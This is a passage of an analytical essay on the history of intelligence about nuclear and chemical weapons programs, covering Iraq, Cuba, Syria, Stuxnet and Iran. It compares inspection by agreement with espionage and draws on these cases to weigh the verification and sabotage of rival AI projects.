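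The intelligence agencies had already stopped treating earlier failures to find weapons as evidence that Iraq had none. The CIA wrote in a memorandum on the mobile factories that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM", the UN inspection body of the 1990s, "indicate they are well hidden". An empty search should make an analyst less confident that weapons exist, unless the search had no chance of finding them. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that weapons exist, and that each search would find real ones half the time. After one empty search the analyst should be about 82 percent sure, after two 69 percent and after three 53 percent. If any weapons would be too well hidden for a search to find, the analyst can reasonably stay at 90 percent but has no reason to become more confident.

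### Why Iraq could not prove its innocence

Iraq truthfully said in 2002 that it had no weapons of mass destruction, but hardly anyone believed it, and *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why. The regime had hidden its programs in 1991 and then had to decide how much to admit. Both new admissions and continued denial made the UN less likely to lift sanctions.

Iraq had destroyed its weapons secretly in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present. Saddam also had trouble getting his own officials to cooperate. They behaved as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's announcement of Braut-Hegghammer's seminar, *Cheater's Dilemma*.

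In Duelfer's account, Saddam acted more deliberately. He told interrogators that he had left his possession of such weapons ambiguous to deter Iran. According to the Acronym Institute's summary, he also wanted his own commanders to believe in the weapons so that they wouldn't overthrow him. Both accounts could be true. Saddam may have wanted some doubt, and his frightened officials may have created more of it than was useful to him.

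Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of the decisions to stop weapons work. Senior Iraqi officers believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons, though they didn't know what it contained. A spy among the generals might sincerely have reported weapons that did not exist, just as an Indian cabinet minister in 1998 might sincerely have reported that no nuclear test was coming. A government that quietly gave up a dangerous AI project could be in Iraq's position, since deleting files in private would be no easier to prove than destroying anthrax.

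### Competing explanations

The first official inquiries mostly blamed the analysts' methods. The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them, and it blamed groupthink. Butler's review found that the British government's public case had also relied more heavily on the intelligence than was justified. The Silberman-Robb commission accepted that it had been reasonable to suspect Iraq, but found that the suspicion had hardened until analysts required proof that Iraq did not have weapons. Some analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

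Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the case for *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), agreed that the analysis was poor but doubted that better work would have reversed the conclusion. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programs and obstructed inspectors, and the simplest explanation was that he still had something to hide. Jervis thought careful analysts would still have concluded that Iraq probably had weapons, but with much less certainty. That seems right for chemical and biological weapons but less convincing for the nuclear program, where the State Department's analysts reached a sounder judgment from the same evidence.

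Foreign intelligence services also believed Iraq had the weapons, which gives Jervis some support, but less than it seems to. The services shared reports, often without identifying the sources, so several of them could have been relying on the same person.

In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner puts more weight on politics. He argues that leaders who have publicly committed to a controversial policy have reason to press intelligence agencies for support, and that the White House did this over Iraq. The official inquiries concluded otherwise. The commission found no analyst who had changed a judgment under pressure, but that finding relies heavily on the analysts' own word, and people are not very good at telling what has influenced them. The commission also heard from a senior intelligence officer about a "zeitgeist" in which war seemed inevitable. After the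 war, two analysts who pressed the CIA's weapons center to correct its mistakes said they were told to leave the center.

Pressure from the White House can't explain why the agencies first went wrong about Curveball and the tubes. Curveball's reports raised their estimates in 2000, before George W. Bush took office, and the CIA had reached its conclusion about the tubes in 2001, well before the public campaign for war. Pressure could more plausibly explain why the agencies' language hardened in the autumn of 2002, when the estimated chemical stockpile rose from between 10 and 100 metric tons to between 100 and 500. Even then the agencies resisted on some points, including Saddam's supposed ties to al-Qaeda, which Cheney and others were eager to assert.

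A better estimate might not have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides historians into those who think the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, the errors in the estimate did more to win support for the invasion than to cause it.

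## Programs that intelligence services found and described correctly

In 2002, American intelligence agencies assessed Libya's nuclear program correctly while misjudging Iraq's weapons programs. They had informants inside the smuggling network that sold Libya its nuclear equipment, but for Iraq's germ weapons they relied on a man their analysts had never met. American and British intelligence have correctly described several other weapons programs, though in most cases they made a mistake first, and they usually still missed something important.

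### Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1961

The inflated forecasts of Soviet missiles grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. The journalist Fred Kaplan traces this history in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many. A 1956 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) predicted that the Soviets could have 500 within four or five years. CIA economists then examined the tail numbers in photographs of the planes. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building the planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so its output was about half the NIE's figure.

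The agencies dropped the bomber forecast after the Soviets launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. A month later they predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence had no solid evidence for this figure and kept the number from the bomber forecast. CIA scientists who monitored Soviet test flights had counted only six intercontinental launches by the summer of 1958, while an American missile maker expected a missile to need at least twenty before it was ready for service. But the tests might have resumed at any time, and the agencies did not postpone the date for 500 missiles to mid-1963 until February 1960.

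The table shows how many intercontinental missiles or launchers the agencies expected the Soviets to have by the middle of 1963.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 400 (the CIA's choice) | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150 to 300 | 100 to 200 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75 to 125 | Agreed with main estimate | About 250 |

The Army's and Navy's low forecasts of the Soviet force were the closest to the truth, but few people at the CIA took them seriously. Kaplan says one reason was that each service's forecast suited its budget interests. A large Soviet force was the Air Force's best argument for more bombers and missiles, which would leave less money for the Army and Navy. Another reason was that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

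Satellites and a spy changed the U.S. count of Soviet intercontinental missiles. The first fully successful satellite flight, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. Analysts knew what to look for because U-2s had photographed the missile test range at Tyuratam in 1957, and launch sites elsewhere turned out to look much like it. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was working for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had hardly any intercontinental missiles. His word alone did not settle the matter, and in June the agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers.

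Three months later they cut this to between 10 and 25, in an NIE that the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put the missiles. Many suspected sites had proved empty, but two of the five confirmed or possible missile complexes were in places that nobody had suspected, so the analysts set the top of their range high enough to allow for a few more they hadn't seen. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviets had deployed the missile at only one operational site, so the bottom of the range was probably closer to the true number.

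The correction took almost four years. In the meantime, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs. The 1959 NIE had concluded that the Soviet Union might have 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960, and that this many could destroy almost all American bomber bases. If Washington had committed to attacking any rival that came close to such a capability, its own estimates would have given it grounds to attack.

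### Cuba, 1962

In August 1962 John McCone, the CIA's director, argued that the Soviets knew they were behind in nuclear missiles and would probably try to correct the imbalance. He could hardly have argued this before the missile count was corrected. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) reports that McCone raised the possibility of missiles in Cuba as early as 10 August. On 29 August a U-2 photographed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles there, and he concluded that they were there to stop American planes from seeing what came next. Almost nobody agreed, since the Soviets had sent the same anti-aircraft missiles to other client states.

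The NIE of 19 September judged that putting Soviet medium-range missiles in Cuba would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". Missile equipment had reached San Cristóbal, in the west of the island, only a day or two earlier. Smith defended the drafters' wording, but Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that "we came down on the wrong side".

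Kent blamed the shortage of evidence and the oddity of the Soviet decision. The CIA's inspector general reviewed more than a thousand reports from observers in the six months to 14 October and found eight that could relate to the missiles. Kent thought at most three of these should have made anyone pause, and none of those three had arrived by 19 September. Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on the Soviet record of caution. They correctly judged that Americans would not tolerate the missiles and assumed Khrushchev knew it too. Kent wrote that they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

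He was right that there was little evidence, but that was partly because the administration had nearly stopped looking. On 9 September China shot down a U-2 flown by a pilot based in Taiwan. The next day Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, pressed for less risky flights over Cuba. Four short missions replaced the next planned overflight. Two stayed over international waters, and two crossed only small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The CIA also cancelled any mission when forecasters expected clouds over more than a quarter of the sky, so the four flights took weeks to complete. On 4 October McCone complained that nobody had photographed the western end of the island for over a month.

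A U-2 flew over San Cristóbal on 14 October, and analysts identified the missiles the next day, about four weeks after the equipment arrived. That was still early enough, because only six to eight missiles were ready to fire by 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them, according to the Soviet commander cited in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012).

The historian Raymond Garthoff credits American intelligence with finding the Soviet missiles in Cuba in time for Kennedy to force their removal, but adds that it never identified the large Soviet force protecting them. On 20 October the CIA estimated 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet troops were on the island, while Klein puts the true number at more than 40,000.

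Failing to detect the nuclear warheads was more dangerous. Norris writes that American officials did not believe any had arrived, but a Soviet ship had unloaded 90 on 4 October, and 68 more came on 23 October. Some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an American landing. American officials did not learn about these weapons until a conference in 1992, though their generals had been preparing to invade soon after 28 October. The launch sites were big enough to photograph from the air, but the warheads were harder to find because they could be kept in parked vans.

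### China, 1964

Two years later the agencies correctly identified a test site but misjudged when China would use it. On 26 August 1964 they reported that satellite photographs had convinced them that Lop Nur, in China's western desert, was a nuclear test site. They thought it could be ready in about two months. But they believed China did not yet have enough material for a bomb, so on balance they expected no test before the end of the year.

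US analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and the only suitable reactor they knew of was small and new. The bomb in fact used uranium from the Lanzhou plant, which analysts had judged in 1962 to be years from producing it. On 29 September 1964, Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might test a device in the near future, and it did so on 16 October.

The analysts had made a similar mistake before 1949, when they set aside evidence of calcium shipments because they believed the Soviets were short of uranium ore. Both times they discounted good evidence of activity because of a weaker estimate of the rival's supplies. In 1964, however, the photographs gave officials a reason to warn the public anyway.

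### Programs and tests stopped under pressure

South Korea and Taiwan both depended on the United States for their defence, so Washington could act on what it learned. Sokolski reports that the White House pressed South Korea to give up its weapons project almost as soon as the evidence appeared, and acted on the very first signs in Taiwan. He gives politics much of the credit, because Congress had discovered that India used American heavy water to make its first bomb, after the State Department had denied it, and the executive branch did not want a second embarrassment. He dates the pressure on South Korea to the late 1970s, but it started earlier. Seoul gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in January 1976, after months of American objections. A program that has to order such a plant from abroad is much easier to detect than one that can build its own.

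Taiwan promised in the 1970s not to extract plutonium, then secretly resumed the work in the 1980s. The CIA knew because Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was its agent. In January 1988 the agency brought him to the United States, and the US government then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor and end the project. Chang could explain the purpose of work that an outsider might have taken for civilian research. It also helped that Taiwan could not risk ignoring the United States.

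Governments have also called off nuclear tests after learning that other countries had seen the preparations. Hansen writes that in July 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed South Africa preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow asked Washington for help, and the Americans, who had apparently missed the preparations, confirmed them with their own satellites. South Africa did not test there, but it went on building bombs, and the arsenal it eventually disclosed surprised American intelligence. In May 1982 Indira Gandhi authorised two Indian tests, then cancelled them when her foreign secretary, back from Washington, told her that the Americans knew about the preparations.

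### Libya and the Khan network

Libya tried to get nuclear weapons from 1970 to 1990 without success. In 1995 it approached A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who ran a black market in enrichment technology. Khan delivered the first twenty centrifuges in 1997, and in 2000 they reached a final agreement on a complete weapons capability. According to Hansen, American intelligence worked out the details of Libya's program only after discovering how much business Libya did with Khan.

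The CIA reportedly recruited a Swiss businessman in 2000 to track Khan's network, and it worked with Britain's MI6 on Libya. The two services waited to act because moving early would have exposed their informants and perhaps left part of the network in business. Meanwhile Khan's customers kept buying, and by 2002 Libya had a bomb design.

In March 2003 Muammar Qadhafi, Libya's leader, secretly offered to negotiate. The talks dragged on until the autumn, when a tip led to a search in an Italian port of the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Within two weeks Western inspectors were visiting Libyan sites, and in December Libya publicly gave up its nuclear weapons program. Since Qadhafi had made his offer about half a year before the seizure, the intelligence probably did more to stop him from hiding things than to persuade him to negotiate.

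### Iran's plant at Fordow

On 25 September 2009 President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had written to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the plant a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years. No centrifuges were running yet. The plant had room for about 3,000, which was too few to fuel a power station but enough to produce the material for about one bomb a year.

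Tunnelling into a mountain protects a plant from bombs, but satellites can photograph the digging, so this plant might have escaped notice for longer in an ordinary industrial building. The agencies watched the site long enough to work out what the tunnels were for before they accused anyone.

The agencies' record on Iran was weaker in other ways. Hansen writes that until 2000 they did not know how closely Iran was working with Khan. In November 2007 they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003, and they counted secret enrichment work as part of that program. Iran has said that it started building the Fordow enrichment plant in the second half of 2007.

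### What helped in these cases

Analysts most reliably identified objects that were large, fixed and slow to build, such as launch sites and tunnels. Where there was nothing distinctive to photograph, as in Taiwan's laboratories and Khan's workshops, they needed an agent or a shipment they could trace. Agents also helped analysts interpret photographs, as Penkovsky did by supplying technical details of Soviet missiles and of how the Soviets organised the units that fired them.

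The sources gave much better evidence of a program's existence than of its size. American intelligence suspected by 1960 that Israel was developing a bomb at Dimona. In the 1980s it estimated that Israel had 20 to 30 weapons, until a former Dimona employee, Mordechai Vanunu, gave a newspaper photographs in 1986 that suggested 100 to 200. Analysts also had trouble judging the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and the size of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons organization.

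Time mattered as much as the sources. Analysts had years to watch Fordow and the Khan network, and the Soviet missile estimate improved only after several wrong versions. In Cuba, they found the equipment about four weeks after it arrived, and would have found it sooner if the reconnaissance planes had flown. Before India's 1998 tests, they had only three days after the suspicious photographs of bulldozers. If states threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects, the rate of mistaken strikes would depend partly on whether they had months or only days to check their intelligence.

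### Why successes are undercounted

A failure usually becomes public through an event, such as a surprise test or an invasion that finds no weapons. A successful source may still be working, so the agency has a strong reason to keep it secret. The Swiss authorities arrested the CIA's informants in the Khan network for exporting illegal equipment, and in 2007 the government dropped the case and destroyed their electronic files. The State Department's text of the September 1961 estimate still has blanks in place of many of the lines about how the agencies got their information. In 2023 the CIA was still clearing papers about Cuba for release, including a version of Lehman (1962), *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*. When Sokolski published his findings, six of the eight case histories behind them were still in security review.

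Secrecy can also lead to someone else getting credit for an intelligence service's discovery. An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, but according to Hansen, American intelligence had been monitoring its construction since 2001, and some officials already suspected its purpose.

Stopping a program early prevents the event that would have confirmed the forecast. South Korea never built a bomb, and it might have given up for reasons of its own, so nobody can show that an analyst who predicted one in 1975 was correct. The same is true of Gandhi's cancelled tests. A historian who compares forecasts with outcomes could count these warnings as false alarms.

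It's hard to say how large the bias is, because secrecy hides failures too. Holland shows that the Kennedy administration worked hard to conceal the five weeks of restricted flights over Cuba, and for a time worried more about that secret than about its private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. The people who describe the successes also often had a part in them. Kent wrote that formal estimates had been right in "hundreds of cases", but he had overseen many of those estimates and did not list the cases.

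## Strikes and sabotage carried out on the strength of intelligence

The United States could pressure South Korea and Taiwan into ending their projects because both governments depended on it. Where pressure looked unlikely to work, states have sometimes attacked instead. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities.

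In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that fear of retaliation or condemnation did not deter attackers, and that attacks were more likely when a state believed its rival might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. Attackers therefore seem to act largely on their judgment of a rival's intentions, about which intelligence services often have the least evidence.

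An attacker also has to know that the program exists, that the target is an important part of it, and whether the attack worked afterwards. Good evidence for one of these judgments does little to support the others.

### Osirak, 1981

Osirak was a research reactor that France was helping Iraq build at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had started running. The Israeli government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, and said that bombing it after it started would spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

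Israel had no trouble identifying the Osirak reactor as a target, since French engineers worked there and the IAEA inspected the site. It was less clear whether Iraq had a weapons program. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concluded from new Iraqi sources that it did not yet have one. According to *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, a National Interest piece that summarises her article, the nuclear effort lacked direction and political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best". The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium, and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq doing so.

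After the attack, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack triggered a secret weapons program but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route.

Defenders of Israel's attack can argue that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990 because it was on the slower route. Critics can argue that Iraq might not have been trying to build a bomb at all without the attack. The critics seem to have the better case, because the defenders have to assume that Saddam could have fooled both France and the inspectors for years with an unsuitable reactor. But Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, so he might have started a weapons program in the 1980s anyway.

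The strike's effect on intelligence is easier to judge. Israel had destroyed the part of Iraq's nuclear program that foreigners could see, and the replacement work went on in buildings they did not recognise as nuclear sites. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal International Security, warns that an attack can drive a program underground and leave the attacker with "a false sense of security".

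### Iraq, 1991

In January 1991 the United States and its allies began a bombing campaign against Iraq that lasted about six weeks. Tuwaitha was one of the targets. On 23 January President George H. W. Bush said the attacks had put Saddam out of the business of building nuclear bombs for a long time.

On the eve of the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition's target list contained only two Iraqi nuclear sites. UN inspectors later found more than twenty, sixteen of which they considered main facilities. The coalition was right that Iraq had a nuclear program, and it could destroy almost any building it chose, but it did not know where most of the program was. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away large magnetic uranium-enrichment machines that had survived the bombing.

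Bush's claim shows the problem with judging a campaign by its target list. Pilots' reports and photographs can confirm damage to the listed sites, but they cannot show whether the list left out any sites. The attackers discovered their mistake only because they won the war and could impose inspections on Iraq.

### The al-Shifa factory, 1998

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials believed the factory had a role in making the nerve agent VX and links to Osama bin Laden. Their main physical evidence was soil that an agent had collected near the factory. A laboratory had found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used in one method of making VX.

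A single positive sample was weak evidence. The laboratory could have made a mistake, as the one in Minnesota evidently did in the yellow rain case, or the chemical could have come from somewhere else. Even if someone had stored EMPTA at the factory, that would not show that anyone made it there. The State Department's intelligence bureau had doubts about the case before the attack.

American officials also knew surprisingly little about the factory. They said at first that it did not make medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers, and the UN had approved a contract for it to send veterinary medicine to Iraq. They learned only after the attack that a businessman, Salah Idris, had bought it a few months earlier. The US government froze his bank accounts, then released the money in 1999 after he sued. A chemist working for his lawyers found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins, but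 the test came too late to rule out that it had once been there.

Senior Clinton administration officials continued to defend the decision, but no independent evidence has emerged to support it. Al-Shifa was probably a false alarm. Sudan asked for a UN investigation of the site, which might have settled the matter, but the United States opposed it.

### Syria's reactor, 2007

The American agencies had much better evidence about Syria's reactor, and they stated their confidence in each part of it separately. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), a transcript released by the US government, describes how they found the reactor. By 2003 they judged that contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians probably concerned a nuclear project. In 2005 they received indications that the project was in the Deir al-Zor region of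 eastern Syria, and they searched satellite images and found a large, unidentified building near the Euphrates.

US analysts could not tell from satellite images what the building was for, because Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to hide its resemblance to North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. In spring 2007, Israel gave them dozens of photographs that showed it was a reactor. The photographs had been taken on the ground during construction, some of them inside the building. The analysts confirmed that they showed the same place by matching the windows, doors and a ventilation duct to those in the satellite images. Nobody had been able to check Curveball's account of Iraq's mobile factories this thoroughly.

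The officials told President George W. Bush with high confidence that the building was a reactor, and that Syria and North Korea had long been cooperating on nuclear matters. They had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it. They also believed it was for weapons, because it could not produce electricity and was ill-suited to research, but they had low confidence in that judgment. They had not found a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and one official agreed with a reporter that the project made no sense without one.

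The United States considered demanding that Syria dismantle the reactor and threatening force if it refused. Israel saw the reactor as a threat to its existence and bombed it on 6 September 2007. The Americans thought the reactor could have started operating within weeks or months.

Syria's attempt to hide the ruins helped confirm the American analysis. When the Syrians blew up the remains of the building, they exposed heavy concrete structures where a computer model based on the photographs had put them. But they also removed much of the evidence that inspectors would need. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA regretted that nobody had given it the information in time and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

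The IAEA still concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Syria said it was a military site connected with missiles and the pumps on the river supplied a water treatment plant. But before the attack the pumps were not connected to that plant, and they could move enough water to cool a reactor of the size the Americans described. The agency could not say what three other suspected sites were for.

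Bashar al-Assad fell in late 2024, and in July 2026 the new Syrian government told the IAEA about another site. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there in fuel rods, according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026). They had to tear down walls to reach it, Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. The IAEA also linked one of the three older sites to "planned reprocessing activities", meaning the extraction of plutonium.

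In 2008 the Americans could not account for the Syrian reactor's fuel or the means of extracting plutonium. Their belief that the reactor was for weapons now looks very likely to be right, though Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, would say only that the Syrians' intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). Low confidence was still reasonable given the evidence the Americans had at the time.

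Israel's attack also seems to have worked. Syria is not known to have tried to replace the reactor, and civil war broke out in 2011. But the reactor's fuel stayed hidden for almost nineteen years, and there was more of it than the about 50 tonnes that a Yongbyon-type reactor holds at once. Syria could not make plutonium from the fuel without a reactor. If it had been able to build another, it would already have had the fuel to start it.

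### Stuxnet and the plant at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, while concealing that they were under attack. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Journalists have reported that the United States and Israel built it, but neither government has admitted this.

Stuxnet's makers must have had detailed intelligence about the Natanz enrichment plant. The worm did nothing harmful unless it found the right industrial controllers, and part of its code matched the way Natanz arranged its centrifuges, in groups of 164. It made the rotors spin much too fast and later slowed them almost to a stop, while hiding the changes from the plant's operators.

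Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage Stuxnet did. IAEA inspectors, who visited Natanz regularly, saw that Iran had taken about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009. But Iranian centrifuges often broke without sabotage, and the plant's output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. Estimates of the delay to the program range from almost nothing to about two years.

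Hendrycks and colleagues propose covertly tampering with a rival's AI training runs as an early step in deterrence. The closest precedent is probably Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges at Natanz. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a saboteur might not know whether the tampering had worked. The Stuxnet attackers could at least look for effects in the centrifuge counts that inspectors published, but AI projects have no equivalent reports. Stuxnet also did not stay secret, because it spread to computers around the world and researchers analyzed it.

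### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran had declared all three sites to the IAEA, so their locations were known, but the attackers agreed less about what Iran intended. In March 2025 the American agencies had told Congress that they still judged Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, while Israel said it had evidence of recent steps towards one.

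Within days American officials gave very different accounts of the damage. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency's preliminary estimate was that they had delayed the program by a few months, while the CIA's director said some facilities would take years to rebuild. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different things. Iran might need years to rebuild its large plants but only months to make one bomb, if it could recover its enriched uranium and had a small hidden plant to enrich it further. According to Middle East Eye (2026), which cites Reuters, the American agencies estimated that before the June 2025 attack Iran needed about three to six months to build a bomb, and that afterward it needed about nine months to a year. By those estimates,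 the strikes added about three to nine months.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in early 2026. Two months into the war, the Miami Herald reports, Iran was still estimated to need up to a year to build a bomb if it decided to. Because the estimate counts from that decision, it does not shrink just because time passes. The unchanged estimate suggests that the second campaign had done little further damage to Iran's ability to build a bomb.

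Much of the remaining uncertainty is about Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says that the stock probably survived the June 2025 strikes. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that in February the IAEA put the amount at Isfahan at about 440 kilograms, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, later estimated that 265 to 287 kilograms were at Isfahan, as much as 80 at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Iran keeps most of the uranium as a gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so it could move hundreds of kilograms without heavy equipment.

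Satellite monitoring has not established where Iran's uranium is. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that in February 2026 the IAEA could see vehicles going to and from the tunnels at Isfahan, but without access it could not tell the purpose of activity at the struck sites. By June, Iran was collapsing the tunnels and mining the entrances, according to a CNN report cited in Crissy's *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (2026). That would make the uranium harder to seize, but American intelligence sources thought it could also help Iran claim that it could not reach the material itself. In August, according to Ynet, American agencies reportedly believed that the Iranians could still get in through a narrow opening.

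Iran may also have facilities that the attackers know much less about. Reuters (2026) reported in February that Iran had never let the IAEA into its fourth declared enrichment site. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported that satellite images from July showed repairs at the Parchin military complex and at Pickaxe Mountain, a site dug into rock near Natanz, but none at the three main plants. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain. He would need to know what was inside to judge whether a strike was worthwhile.

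Western officials now think Iran is more likely to pursue a bomb in secret than it was before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*. That account is secondhand, and officials could be wrong about Iran's intentions, as they have been about other countries'. The loss of information is better documented. IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify uranium enriched to this level every month. In September 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency had lost track of Iran's stock more than a year earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post.

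## Inspection by agreement compared with espionage

Until the attacks of June 2025, IAEA inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium because Iran had agreed to admit them. Inspectors can count, weigh and sample things, but usually only in places the host government lets them enter. Spies need no permission, but they mostly work from photographs, intercepted messages and other people's accounts. Outsiders used both methods on Iraq and North Korea, so we can compare what each one found.

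### Iraq before and after 1991

Before 1991 the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. Its inspectors went to Tuwaitha about twice a year, compared the reactor fuel with Iraq's declaration and found nothing missing. They were right about the fuel, but Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings, some at Tuwaitha itself, that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Espionage did little better, since the coalition knew of only two of Iraq's nuclear sites when the Gulf War began. The clean inspection reports may still have done some harm, because they were easy to read as clearing the whole country.

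After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq much wider powers. The IAEA inspected the nuclear program, and a new body, UNSCOM, inspected the missile, chemical and biological programs. UNSCOM had no means of collecting intelligence and had to rely on what governments gave it, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. It needed the information quickly, because Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days.

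Some inspectors began to eavesdrop for themselves. Time reports that Scott Ritter, a former US marine who led inspections, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply scanners that could pick up the radios and mobile phones of Iraqi security units. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997 Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, worried that an Iraqi search would expose them.

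In 1996 US technicians installed equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. They also hid antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications, according to a *Washington Post* report that the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises. In a separate operation against the Iraqi security services, the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Administration officials blamed Iraq for this, the Arms Control Association adds, because the same institutions guarded both the weapons and the regime. They had a point, but this overlap also meant that Saddam could not easily tell an inspection from preparations for a coup.

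What Washington did with the material it kept is disputed. CBS News quotes an American official as saying that "no intelligence that was gathered to support UNSCOM" had been used in efforts to change the regime. That wording doesn't cover intelligence the agencies gathered for their own purposes.

The press reports appeared in early 1999, after the inspectors had left Iraq ahead of the American and British bombing of December 1998, so the scandal did not end the inspections, but it probably made them harder to restart. Inter Press Service reported that the claims had badly hurt Washington at the UN and seemed to vindicate Iraq's complaints. Ritter said that the CIA had infiltrated and fatally compromised the UN team, according to Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999). UN weapons inspectors did not return for almost four years, during which American estimates went from caution to high confidence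 that Iraq had weapons.

### North Korea

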